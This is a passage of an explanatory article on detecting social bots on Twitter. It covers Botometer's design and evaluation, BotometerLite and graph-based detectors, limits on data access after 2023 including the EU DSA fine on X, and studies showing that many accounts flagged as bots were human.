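| Purchased follower | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.85 (fake follower) | 0.85 |
| Busy campaigner | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.60 (astroturf) | 0.35 |

The general forest alone would have missed the purchased follower at a threshold of 0.5. If the campaigner's astroturf score rose from 0.60 to 0.70, its final score would jump from 0.35 to 0.70, although only ten trees had changed their votes. The rule tends to push scores away from the middle, which makes accounts look easier to classify than they may be.

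Taking the highest score catches more bots but also flags more humans by mistake, as does flagging an account that breaks any one of several fixed rules. The general forest limits these errors because its result can override a specialised forest's when it strongly indicates a human.

### Gains on accounts left out of training

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues compared the new design with version 3 on six collections that they had kept entirely or mostly out of the training data. They also merged these collections, without duplicates, into one large test. F1 in the table is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low.

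| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of six collections | Version 3 | 52% | 42% | 47% |
| Average of six collections | Specialised forests | 64% | 84% | 73% |
| All collections merged | Version 3 | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| All collections merged | Specialised forests | 70% | 86% | 77% |

Averaged over the six collections, recall doubled and precision improved, but the gain was much smaller in the merged test. The average gives every collection equal weight, including one with only 27 bots, and two of the collections used the same 875 bots. In the merged test, three quarters of the bots came from a single collection of accounts that tweeted about shares, and version 3 may already have been fairly good at finding those bots.

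Two of the six collections also contained self-declared bots that were in the new detector's training data. When the researchers removed these bots from training and tested again, F1 was still 84% on one collection and 80% on the other, so the overlap alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The new design found more bots, but its flags were not much more reliable. The merged test had 9,432 bots and 8,862 humans. With a recall of 86% and a precision of 70%, the new design must have flagged about 8,100 bots and 3,500 humans, or 39% of all the humans. At Botometer's own prior of 15% bots, the same error rates would give a precision of 28%. The true precision may be higher, because most of the humans came from the collection of accounts that tweeted about company shares. Those accounts were labelled by looking for signs of coordination, so some of the "humans" could be bots that acted alone.

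The new design had an AUC of 0.99 when CNetS deployed it, but the researchers calculated that figure by cross-validation after adding most of the test collections to the training data. It therefore measures performance on accounts similar to those the detector has already learned from. The 84% recall is better evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar bots, though recall varies a lot between collections. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues warn that it is easy to pick examples that make any detector look bad.

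The new design is also easier to update, because the researchers can train one more specialised forest for a new kind of bot and leave the others alone. In a test with up to 800 newly labelled accounts, added 50 at a time, this method learned faster than version 3 did when retrained from scratch. Labelling 800 accounts would cost less than $1,000, at the minimum-wage estimate of $1.21 for five judgements per account.

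### What Botometer does better than fixed rules

Botometer can combine several pieces of evidence. A rule that flags accounts posting more than ten tweets a day catches every journalist who tweets that often, but a classifier may give such a journalist a low bot score because she replies to people and posts at irregular times. However, *Online Human-Bot Interactions* found that the humans its classifier misclassified as bots included unusually active users, especially frequent retweeters.

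Botometer is also harder to evade than a published posting limit. If an operator keeps each bot to nine tweets a day, Botometer may still detect the bots from their usernames, their contacts or the timing of their tweets. But the website was open to anyone with a Twitter account, so an operator could adjust a bot until its score fell. Yang and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers combined automatic and manual actions to create bots that a supervised classifier labelled as human.

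Both methods work poorly on accounts with little activity. The Star Wars bots each sent no more than 11 tweets, which leaves few words, contacts or intervals between tweets to measure.

People flagged by Botometer will also find it harder to challenge the decision than people flagged by a tweet limit. A forest's score comes from 100 trees, each with many questions, and even the six specialised scores show only which kind of bot the account resembles.

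### What it inherits from its labels

Botometer learns what counts as a bot only from its training data, which is an odd mixture. Yang and colleagues list about 37,600 bots used for version 4. Nearly half came from one collection of accounts that promoted pornography. The two collections of specifically political bots contained 567, or 1.5% of the total. Counting the 991 bots that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome as political raises the share to only about 4%. The separate astroturf forest keeps the larger collections from outweighing these examples, but it still has few to learn from. This is a serious weakness in a tool that researchers often use to study elections.

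The human labels have problems too. More than a fifth of the roughly 26,400 human accounts belonged to celebrities, some of whom presumably had staff or software posting for them. These labels conflict with another set used for version 4, in which Gilani and colleagues' students labelled famous accounts such as CNN's as bots if they consistently used automation.

Politicians' accounts cause a similar conflict. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 on accounts that included American and German politicians, all counted as human. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues objected that this was unrealistic, since politicians' staff often use scheduling tools, but then added the same politicians to version 4's training data, still labelled as human. This may have reduced the number of politicians Botometer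 classified as bots, but it also meant training the detector on labels its developers had called unrealistic.

Labels can also go out of date. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found 332 accounts in the training data that the new design scored as likely bots, although people had labelled them as human and version 3 had given them low scores. They inspected 50 of these and concluded that most of the labels were no longer accurate. Some accounts had been inactive for years, and others now posted spam or were controlled by outside applications. Three quarters of the 332 came from the honeypot project, so the researchers dropped that whole collection from version 4. They found these errors because the forests gave different scores, so they would have missed any outdated label that misled all the forests in the same way.

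Botometer has had trouble getting new data since X ended free access to its API in 2023. The tool switched to an archive called Botometer X, which holds scores based on data collected before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, a June 2024 notice from Indiana University's social media observatory (OSoMe). The university's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api* adds that users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves. A researcher can therefore still look up an account from the 2020 election, but must obtain a newer account's tweets before Botometer can score it.

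## BotometerLite and the problem of scoring millions of accounts

Botometer classified accounts quickly, but it first had to get each account's data from Twitter. Version 4 needed the account's 200 latest tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it. Twitter limited how often a program could request these, so a program could check at most 43,200 accounts a day with one API key (the code that identifies it to Twitter).

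Profiles were much quicker to collect, at up to 8.6 million a day per key. Yang, Varol and colleagues therefore designed a classifier that used only the profile (*Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection*, 2019) and released it as BotometerLite alongside version 4. The table shows how long one key would take to fetch the data for different samples, including the two from the 2016 studies.

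| Accounts | Tweets and mentions | Profiles only |
|---|---:|---:|
| 313,832 (Brexit referendum) | 7 days | 53 minutes |
| 1 million | 23 days | 2.8 hours |
| 3.7 million (US election) | 86 days | 10 hours |
| 14 million | 324 days | 1.6 days |

Computing took little time by comparison. In a speed test, a desktop computer with 8 GB of memory ran the new classifier fast enough to score almost 900 million tweets a day, when Twitter users posted about 500 million. At that rate, it could have scored 14 million accounts in about 22 minutes.

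Extra API keys would have helped more. Ten researchers pooling their keys could have cut the 324 days to about 32. Yang and colleagues mention a project that used shared keys to record Twitter's whole public stream.

*Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (2017) had already relied on profiles to look for bots among more than two million users who had discussed the French presidential election. Scoring them all with Botometer would have taken about 46 days with one key. The study instead used a simpler detector based on account information it had already collected, partly because Botometer could not score accounts that Twitter had suspended or their owners had deleted.

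### Twenty features from one profile

BotometerLite replaced Botometer's thousand or more features with 20:

| Kind | Features |
|---|---|
| Totals | Tweets, followers, accounts followed, likes given, and public lists that include the account |
| Speeds | Each of the five totals divided by the account's age |
| Balance | Followers divided by accounts followed |
| Names and description | Lengths of the username, display name and description; digits in each name; how ordinary the username's letter pairs are |
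| Yes or no | Default profile design, background image, verified status |

Yang and colleagues used an account's age to calculate the speeds but did not make age a feature. A dataset's typical account age depends on when researchers collected it, and including age made the classifier less accurate.

The letter-pair feature measures how random a username looks. Twitter usernames could contain 63 different characters (upper- and lower-case letters, digits and the underscore), which form 63 × 63 = 3,969 possible pairs. The researchers measured how common each pair was in more than two million usernames, then scored each name by the geometric mean of its pairs' frequencies. Multiplying the frequencies alone would make every long name look unlikely, but the geometric mean adjusts for length. If the pairs in "anna" have frequencies of 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.3%, the name's score is the cube root of their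 product, or 0.3%. A random name such as "xQ7v" might score 0.02%.

Using so few features makes it easier to see why an account gets a high score. Having a long username or following many accounts pushed scores towards "bot", while having many followers, giving many likes or being verified pushed them towards "human". Someone who has just joined Twitter and followed 200 people may therefore look suspicious. Verification also became a much weaker sign of a human account when Twitter began selling it, since a bot's operator could buy it.

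The speeds are averages over an account's lifetime, so they can hide a sudden change. If an account sends one tweet a day for ten years and then 500 a day for a week, its lifetime average rises only from one to about two. Botometer could have detected the burst in the account's latest 200 tweets, but BotometerLite would barely register it.

### Scoring old tweets

Each tweet downloaded through Twitter's API included a copy of the author's profile, so a researcher who had collected tweets about an election already had everything BotometerLite needed and didn't have to contact Twitter again.

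The copy also recorded the profile as it was when the researcher collected the tweet. If an account tweeted during the 2020 US election and Twitter suspended it in 2021, BotometerLite could still score it in 2022. Botometer would have looked for the account's current data and found none.

*Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022) chose BotometerLite partly for this reason. The study scored the profile attached to each tweet and averaged the scores for each account. Averaging reduces the effect of any one unusual score, but it could hide a real change. For example, if a person's account scores 0.2 on 100 tweets and 0.8 on the next 100 after a spammer takes it over, its average is 0.5.

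The public BotometerLite service was much slower than the classifier itself. *Swinging in the States* (2023) reports that the service accepted 100 accounts per request and 200 requests a day, or 20,000 accounts a day. At that rate, scoring 14 million accounts would take 700 days, more than twice as long as the full Botometer would take at Twitter's limit. To benefit from the faster method, researchers with millions of accounts had to train and run a similar classifier themselves.

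### Choosing five of eight training sets

More training data normally helps a classifier, but labels in different bot datasets can contradict one another. Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether BotometerLite would do better with fewer datasets. They started with the eight that Botometer version 3 had learned from and proceeded as follows:

1. They listed every combination of one or more datasets, 255 in all. Seven contained only bots and one contained only humans, which left 247 usable combinations.
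2. They trained a random forest of 100 trees on each combination.
3. They gave each forest six tests: cross-validation on its own training data, four collections of accounts outside the eight datasets, and a comparison with Botometer's scores for 100,000 random accounts.
4. They ranked the forests on each test and multiplied each forest's six ranks. A forest that came 2nd, 3rd, 1st, 10th, 5th and 4th would get 1,200.
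5. They chose the forest with the lowest product.

The winning classifier used five of the eight datasets, leaving out the honeypot accounts, the bots that promoted pornography and the purchased followers. Those three datasets contained more than four fifths of the labelled bots, so most of them were not needed.

The table compares the winning forest's AUC with those of Botometer version 3 and a profile-only forest trained on all eight datasets.

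| Test | Botometer version 3 | BotometerLite | Trained on all eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Accounts from the 2018 US midterm elections | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Accounts labelled by Gilani and colleagues' students | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Italian retweeters from the RTbust study | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Cross-validation on training data | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

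BotometerLite beat the forest trained on all eight datasets in every row, which is good evidence that choosing the training data carefully can help. But the first four rows are not a completely independent test. Yang and colleagues used the same results to choose it from 247 candidates, so some of its advantage is probably luck.

The results also depend heavily on the kind of account. BotometerLite was almost perfect on the first two collections but not much better than guessing on the Italian retweeters. RTbust had found suspicious groups among those accounts by comparing the times of their retweets, which aren't in the profile data that BotometerLite uses. Botometer used more of each account's activity and did better, but its AUC of 0.71 is still poor.

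BotometerLite also needed a different threshold for unfamiliar accounts. In cross-validation, a threshold of 0.48 gave the highest F1, with 94% precision and 93% recall. On the collections outside the training data, the best threshold was 0.32, with 88% precision and 68% recall.

### What BotometerLite gave up

BotometerLite gives each account a single score, which doesn't indicate whether the account resembles a fake follower, a spammer or another kind of bot. It can't use the wording or timing of tweets, and it can't detect coordination because it judges every account separately. Yang and colleagues left one dataset of stock-market bots out of their experiment because its labels were based on accounts with similar tweeting histories.

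*A comparative study of Bot Detection techniques methods* (2021) found the same trade-off with a different profile-only classifier. The classifier could score accounts as fast as their tweets arrived, but Botometer was more reliable on stock-market bots. The study suggests that Botometer's wider range of features explains the difference.

A researcher could combine the two methods by using profiles to score all 14 million accounts, then running Botometer on the 100,000 most doubtful. Downloading the data for both steps would take about four days with one key. But the second step could not recover bots that the profile classifier had confidently labelled as human.

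### Graph neural networks and an account's neighbours

Some detectors instead collect more data than Botometer did. A graph neural network represents Twitter as a graph, with accounts as points and follows as lines between them. It can use an account's neighbours, meaning the accounts it follows and those that follow it, as evidence about that account.

The network does this by message passing. One round in BotRGCN, a detector of this type, works roughly like this:

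1. Describe each account with a list of numbers based on its profile and tweets.
2. Average the lists of the accounts it follows, and separately average the lists of its followers.
3. Multiply the account's own list and the two averages by weights that the network has learned from labelled accounts.
4. Add the three results and use the sum as the account's new list.

In this invented example, each account has one number, and a higher number means more bot-like. The weights are 0.5 for the account itself, 0.3 for the accounts it follows and 0.2 for its followers.

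| Account | Own number | Average of accounts followed | Average of followers | New number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

For account A, the calculation is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.53. A and B start with the same score, so a profile-only classifier could not tell them apart. After one round, A looks much more suspicious because its neighbours look suspicious.

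In a second round, the neighbours' numbers already contain information from their own neighbours, so A's new number depends on accounts two links away. After the last round, an ordinary classifier labels each account from its final list.

Considering an account's connections when scoring it can help detect a bot that has a convincing profile but belongs to a network of obvious bots. It can also make a person look more like a bot if many bots follow them, which they can't easily prevent.

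### What the graph added in TwiBot-22

Feng and colleagues tested 35 detectors on TwiBot-22, their dataset of a million accounts, and on eight older datasets. One detector, SGBot, was their own version of Yang and colleagues' profile-only classifier. The table compares SGBot with four graph neural networks and with BotRGCN after the researchers removed its graph component.

| Detector | Accuracy on TwiBot-20 | Accuracy on TwiBot-22 | F1 on TwiBot-22 |
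|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SGBot (profile only) | 81.6% | 75.1% | 36.6% |
| BotRGCN without the graph | 82.6% | 75.4% | 41.2% |
| BotRGCN | 85.8% | 79.7% | 57.5% |
| GAT | 83.3% | 79.5% | 55.8% |
| GCN | 77.5% | 78.4% | 54.9% |
| HGT | 86.9% | 74.9% | 39.6% |

GCN gives every neighbour equal weight, while GAT learns to give some neighbours more weight than others. HGT also adjusts these weights by type of link.

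The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test accounts were bots. Feng and colleagues describe a random split of the data, which would make that share about 14%. Labelling every account human would then be 86% accurate, more accurate than any of the 35 detectors. But the published scores don't fit that share. One weak detector had an accuracy of 30.4% and an F1 of 45.3%, which is possible only if at least 29% of the test accounts were bots. With 29% bots, labelling every account human would be 71% accurate.

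At that share, SGBot must have found about 25% of the bots, with a precision of 70%. BotRGCN, the graph detector, found about 47%, with a precision of 73%. It still missed more than half of the bots, but it caught nearly twice as many as SGBot with no loss of precision, a much bigger gain than the 4.6-point difference in accuracy suggests.

The comparison with SGBot doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because BotRGCN also used the text of tweets. Removing only the graph component, which is a better test, lowered BotRGCN's accuracy by about three points on TwiBot-20 and four on TwiBot-22. This suggests the graph helped. But for RGT, another graph neural network, accuracy on TwiBot-22 fell by only 1.1 points.

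The TwiBot-22 labels may also have favoured certain detectors. The classifiers used to produce them included GCN, GAT and R-GCN, the network inside BotRGCN. GCN, GAT and BotRGCN had the three highest accuracies on TwiBot-22. HGT, which was not used in the labelling, was best on TwiBot-20 but scored lower than SGBot on TwiBot-22.

Botometer's accuracy on TwiBot-22 was only 49.9%, but Feng and colleagues tested it without retraining it, while the other detectors could learn from 70% of the dataset before the test.

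Six detectors in the benchmark, including digital DNA, could not handle the full dataset. One of them, a graph-based method that reached 86.7% accuracy on TwiBot-20, ran out of memory.

### The cost of collecting follow links

Downloading the follower graph was a bigger problem than storing it in memory. Before 2023, Twitter's standard API allowed 15 requests for follower lists every 15 minutes, and each reply held up to 5,000 followers. One key could therefore fetch the follower lists of at most 1,440 accounts a day.

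At that rate, one key would take almost two years to collect the followers of a million accounts, and nearly 27 years for 14 million. Fetching the profiles of the same accounts was almost 6,000 times faster. These estimates assume that no account has more than 5,000 followers. An account with ten million followers would need 2,000 requests, or about 33 hours. Twitter had a separate limit of the same size for lists of accounts followed, so a program could collect both lists at once.

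Feng and colleagues saved time by collecting at most 1,000 followers and 1,000 followed accounts for each user they looked up. They added six of each user's neighbours to the dataset and repeated the process. To reach a million accounts, they had to look up about 167,000 users. With one API key, this would have taken about 116 days, but they finished in 13, so they presumably used several keys.

The finished dataset has about 3.7 million follow links, or fewer than four per account. The benchmark suggests that even a small part of the graph can be useful, but it doesn't show how well a graph detector would do with complete data, because most of the accounts' real neighbours are missing.

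### Access after 2023

These calculations describe what researchers could do before X ended free API access in 2023. Botometer can now score a new account only if the researcher supplies the data, which has become much harder to get.

In late 2023, X's free access allowed at most 1,500 posts a month, and its commercial API cost up to $5,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. At 200 posts per account, Botometer could score seven accounts a month with free access. BotometerLite needs only one post with its attached profile, so it could score up to 1,500, but a sample of 14 million accounts would still take nearly 780 years.

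Researchers in Europe may be able to get data through the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires very large online platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU. X did not approve any applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them. It rejected some because it did not consider the research to be solely about systemic risks.

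On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the DSA. As Pingen (2026) explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission objected to X's obstacles to data access, including its ban on scraping (using software to copy information from web pages). It also found that X's advertising records were inadequate and that its paid blue checkmarks misled users.

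Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* reports that, under the decision, a platform can't refuse researchers access to public data just because they don't belong to an institution. The Commission also ruled that charging for access, particularly without offering researchers an alternative, unlawfully restricts their work.

In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the rules on data access and advertising. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promised to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to scrape it. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit.

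The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had called the plan insufficient, particularly its audit arrangements. The Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider. MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that X will be under "enhanced supervision".

Free access will help bot researchers only if they can download enough data. The Commission's announcement does not give a minimum number of posts or profiles. With a daily limit of 20,000 profiles, for example, a sample of 14 million would take 700 days to download.

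X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's case. The Commission said the next day that it would defend the fine, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

A separate part of the DSA could eventually give researchers better evidence than any profile can. In July 2025, the European Commission published rules that let vetted researchers request platforms' internal data (*Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*). This data might include the log-in and device records that only X can see now.

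## Checking the accounts that Botometer called bots

Botometer's developers tested it mainly on accounts that researchers had collected and labelled for the purpose. Critics ran it on accounts whose nature was hardly in doubt, such as members of parliament and self-declared bots, and found error rates ranging from almost nothing to well over half. They also inspected accounts that it had flagged as bots in large samples, and nearly all of those they inspected seemed to belong to people.

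### Politicians and self-declared bots

For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose accounts that they thought a person could classify easily. They used the accounts of 516 German members of parliament and 502 members of the US Congress, along with 928 self-declared bots (mostly in English), 27 German-language bots and 2,161 accounts that the Botometer team had labelled. Version 3 of Botometer scored every account daily from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

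The researchers then resampled the accounts to imitate a Twitter population of 100,000 with 15% bots. They tried two thresholds from published studies, a bot score of 0.76 and a Complete Automation Probability (CAP) of 0.25. The counts below follow from their rounded percentages.

| Accounts | Threshold | Bots flagged, of 15,000 | Humans flagged, of 85,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All five collections | Score 0.76 | 3,000 | 2,100 | 59% |
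| German politicians and self-declared bots | Score 0.76 | 1,500 | 4,750 | 24% |
| All five collections | CAP 0.25 | 4,350 | 3,600 | 55% |
| German politicians and self-declared bots | CAP 0.25 | 2,700 | 6,300 | 30% |

In the second row, Botometer wrongly flagged fewer than 6% of the humans, but it caught only 10% of the bots, so three quarters of the accounts it flagged were human. A researcher who counted the flags would report that about 6% of the accounts were bots, which is less than half the true share.

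Botometer's language-independent score separated US politicians from the self-declared bots well, with an AUC of 0.93. For German politicians and the same bots, the AUC was 0.77. When both the politicians and the bots were German, the English score did worse than the language-independent score (0.68 against 0.76).

Language may not explain the whole gap between the two countries. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser inspected all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found that most had been inactive during the test. The only one who showed any automation had linked her accounts so that her Facebook posts also appeared on Twitter. This is good evidence against the Botometer team's suggestion that politicians' scheduling tools had caused the errors.

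Whether an account counted as a bot also depended on the date it was checked. Over the three months, 27.2% of the self-declared bots had scores both above and below the 0.76 threshold, as did 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US ones. About 38 German members of parliament would therefore have counted as bots on some days and as humans on others.

Gallwitz and Kreil ran similar tests with the more common threshold of 0.5. In April 2018, Botometer flagged 47% of the members of Congress who were on Twitter. In May 2019 it flagged 0.4%, or roughly two people. Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that the developers may have added these politicians to the training data in the meantime. If so, the second result measures how well Botometer classifies accounts it was trained on, and the added data also explains part of the gap between US and German politicians.

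But version 3 also came out in May 2018, between the two tests. Its new features or rescaled scores could explain the fall. The 47% applies to the earlier version, which Botometer's developers replaced within weeks.

Botometer still had high error rates on other groups in May 2019. It flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of dpa, a German news agency. It also missed 36% of a set of known bots from New Scientist and 60.7% of the bots in the Botwiki catalogue. Botwiki's bots, which often post jokes or pictures, don't much resemble the spammers in Botometer's training data.

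Version 4 was trained on both the Botwiki bots and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's politicians, so it probably classifies them much better, but they can no longer serve as an independent test.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Tests on accounts already known to be bots or humans measure how often a detector misclassifies each. The share of flagged accounts that are actually human also depends on how common bots are among the accounts studied, so these tests alone can't establish that share for a real study.

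Suppose a researcher collects 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are bots. The detector catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 10% of the humans. It will flag 450 of the 500 bots, but also 950 of the 9,500 humans. Only 32% of the flagged accounts are bots, and a researcher who counts them all will report that 14% of the accounts are bots instead of 5%.

The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

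| True share of bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision | Share of bots reported |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% | 50% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | 14% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 11% |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 10% |

The reported share is correct in the first row only because the 500 missed bots and the 500 people wrongly flagged as bots cancel out. In the last row, the reported share is 10%, but the discussion has no bots. The detector's AUC is the same in every row.

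### The followers of German political parties

Keller and Klinger (2019), in *Social bots in election campaigns*, used Botometer to study the Twitter followers of seven German parties before and during the 2017 federal election campaign. They reported that the share of social bots rose from 7.1% of 638,674 followers to 9.9% of 838,026 (about 83,000 accounts). Their Botometer threshold of 0.76 was unusually high.

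According to Gallwitz and Kreil, Keller and Klinger did not share their data and could not supply one credible example of a bot when asked. Gallwitz and Kreil therefore repeated the study in May 2019. They found 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, and 270,572 of these (51.8%) scored above 0.76. With a threshold of 0.5, the figure would have been 67%.

Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the 270,572 accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them a sample of 109. They read each account's tweets and its exchanges with other users, and checked when it posted and which applications it used. They judged none of the 109 to be a social bot.

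More than a fifth of the accounts had only ever posted one tweet, and the critics found that Botometer gave any new account with a single tweet a score close to the maximum. One of these accounts belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help in 2017 and never received an answer. A local branch of the conservative CDU party posted often, and sent many of its tweets by pressing the "Tweet" button on Facebook and Instagram. Six other people had sent at least one tweet through a game, probably to earn a reward in it.

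Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best estimate of the number of social bots following the parties was zero, but their sample doesn't quite support that. Even if they labelled all 109 accounts correctly, finding no bots among them is compatible with up to about 2.7% of the flagged accounts, or some 7,300, being bots (at the 95% confidence level). They also inspected none of the 251,419 followers below the threshold, assuming that bots were no more common there. That assumption is reasonable only if Botometer does at least as well as guessing.

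Accounts with only one tweet are hard to classify, because a purchased follower can look exactly like a person who joined Twitter, followed a party and lost interest. The inspectors had too little evidence to distinguish them, so "no sign of automation" is a safer description than "human". But even if every single-tweet account were a fake follower, most of the flagged accounts in the sample would still be false positives.

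### The vaccine "bots"

For their other check, Gallwitz and Kreil had the original list of flagged accounts, from data shared by Adam Dunn and colleagues. Dunn's team had studied how often American Twitter users encountered vaccine tweets from bots between 2017 and 2019. Botometer had scored 5,124,906 accounts that tweeted about vaccines, and 197,971 (3.9%) passed the threshold of 0.5.

Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th flagged account, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed. They judged 116 of the other 121 to be run by humans, with no sign of automation. They searched Google, Facebook and LinkedIn to identify the owners, and found a former director at the World Health Organization, a trauma surgeon and several paediatricians. At least two accounts were in the study only because they had retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations while seeking a blood donor for a sick golden retriever.

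The remaining five used some automation. They included a Dutch feed of research jobs, an account that retweeted anything tagged #GreenEnergy, and a hospital doctor who used a service to find and post medical content. None of the five was trying to spread criticism of vaccines.

If the sample is representative, about 190,000 of the 197,971 accounts that Botometer called bots were human, even though it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the humans it scored. When bots are rare enough, even a low error rate on humans can produce a list made up almost entirely of humans.

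Dunn and colleagues mainly concluded that bots played a limited role, and removing the false positives would make the role of the accounts they flagged even smaller. Gallwitz and Kreil themselves found this conclusion very plausible. Correcting such errors would do much more to weaken a study that claimed bots played a large role.

Other researchers who checked their own samples had similar results. He et al. (2021) inspected 500 random accounts from a debate about wearing masks, 29 of which Botometer had flagged. They found no bots among the 500 and decided that many of the 29 were people who tweeted a great deal. Because they also inspected the 471 accounts that Botometer had not flagged, they could have found bots it had missed. In a vaccine study by Poddar et al. (2021), Botometer flagged 68 of 675 accounts. Only one turned out to be automated, and it shared articles from a personal blog.

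### Does a threshold assume the answer?

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that it is circular to measure how common bots are by counting accounts above a threshold, because the right threshold depends on how common bots are.

A classifier makes the fewest mistakes by flagging only the accounts that are more likely to be bots than humans. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the expected share of bots. Suppose a certain score is six times as likely for a bot as for a human. A researcher who expects 15% of accounts to be bots should flag those with that score, because each has a 51% chance of being a bot. A researcher who expects 10% should not, because the chance is only 40%. If many accounts have that score, the first researcher will report far more bots.

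Gallwitz and Kreil point out that even researchers who keep the standard threshold implicitly assume the same proportion of bots as in the data used to build the detector. For Botometer's calibrated score, that proportion was about half. The assumption matters because the scores of bots and humans overlap a lot in practice.

*Social Bots’ Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter* uses the design they criticise. It reports that 9,122 of 102,844 accounts scored above 0.5 on Botometer, and concludes that 8.87% of the users were social bots. But if Botometer wrongly flags 8.87% of the people in such a discussion, it would produce the same count with no bots present.

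In the 2019 Tagesspiegel article *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, Gallwitz and Kreil report that Klinger had said one could generally assume that 9% to 15% of Twitter accounts were bots. That range came from an earlier version of Botometer, so its agreement with the doubtful estimate of 9.9% among party followers is not independent evidence for that estimate.

The charge of circularity is right about uncorrected counts, but it goes too far if it means that a classifier can never help to measure prevalence. Let *p* be the true share of bots, *f* the share of all accounts flagged, *a* the share of bots flagged and *b* the share of humans flagged. Then

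*p* = (*f* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the base-rate example, *f* is 14%, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%. The formula gives (14 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 5%, the correct share of bots, without requiring a guess at that share first.

The formula is reliable only if the researcher knows *a* and *b* for the accounts in the study. If *b* is really 12%, the answer falls from 5% to 2.6%. Using error rates from another group can make the estimate badly wrong. In the test with German politicians, Botometer flagged 6.25% of the accounts, including 10% of the bots and 5.6% of the humans. With those rates, the formula gives the true share of bots, 15%. If a researcher assumed instead that Botometer flagged only 0.4% of humans, as it did in Congress in May 2019, the estimate would be 61%.

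Gallwitz and Kreil add that researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold. They give no direct evidence that anyone did this deliberately, but the freedom to choose a threshold is a problem even when researchers are honest. The study of German followers is a poor example of their point because its threshold was so high.

### The replies

In a 2022 reply, Yang and colleagues from the Botometer team accept that the tool misclassifies accounts, particularly inactive ones and those unlike its training data. They consider manual checks "extremely valuable", but object to critics who pick small groups of accounts with high error rates and then argue that no detector works or that social bots don't exist.

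Cresci and colleagues answered Gallwitz and Kreil in more detail in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, published in *Social Science Computer Review* in September 2025 after earlier versions had circulated.

One of their objections is that members of Congress and Nobel laureates are not typical Twitter users. This is fair, and Gallwitz and Kreil acknowledge that such lists can't establish how reliable Botometer is in real use. For that reason, they inspected accounts that Botometer had flagged. The objection doesn't apply to those samples, because they selected them by a fixed rule.

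Cresci and colleagues also argue that Gallwitz and Kreil did not really repeat the study of German followers, because they used a different detection model and a different set of accounts. The change of model matters, because accounts can pass a threshold of 0.76 on version 3's calibrated scale when they would have scored well below it on the old one. The jump from 9.9% to 51.8% therefore doesn't show that the original count was wrong. Twitter could also have removed some of the 2017 bots before Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the followers. But none of this confirms that the original 83,000 accounts were bots, since Keller and Klinger published no examples that anyone could check.

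The reply also objects that the critics inspected only 0.04% of the accounts. This objection is weak because the reliability of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not on its share of the population. If the labels are right, a sample of 109 accounts is enough to rule out that 5% or more of the flagged accounts were bots.

The labels are easier to criticise. Cresci and colleagues point out that Gallwitz and Kreil published no written criteria and seemed to change their standard from "automated" to "malicious" or "spreading vaccine-critical information". Gallwitz and Kreil published a list of the accounts with a comment on each, but they don't report having anyone label the accounts independently. They had also criticised Botometer publicly for years, so they may have been more inclined than others to label an account human.

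Few of the accounts would be bots even under a broad definition that counts any account whose tweets were sent with the help of software. In the German sample, the local party branch, the six people who tweeted from games and one user who had posted Instagram links would make eight bots out of 109, or 7%. In the vaccine sample, there would be five out of 121, or 4%, and Gallwitz and Kreil had already left these five out of their estimate of 190,000 misclassified humans. The narrow definition explains how they could write that they had not found "a single social bot", but it doesn't explain the false positives.

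Cresci and colleagues add that the critics assumed suspended accounts were human. In the vaccine check, however, Gallwitz and Kreil excluded the 11 missing accounts, though their estimate assumes that these resembled the rest. If all 11 were bots, the sample would have 16 bots among 132 accounts, and 88% of the flags would still be wrong.

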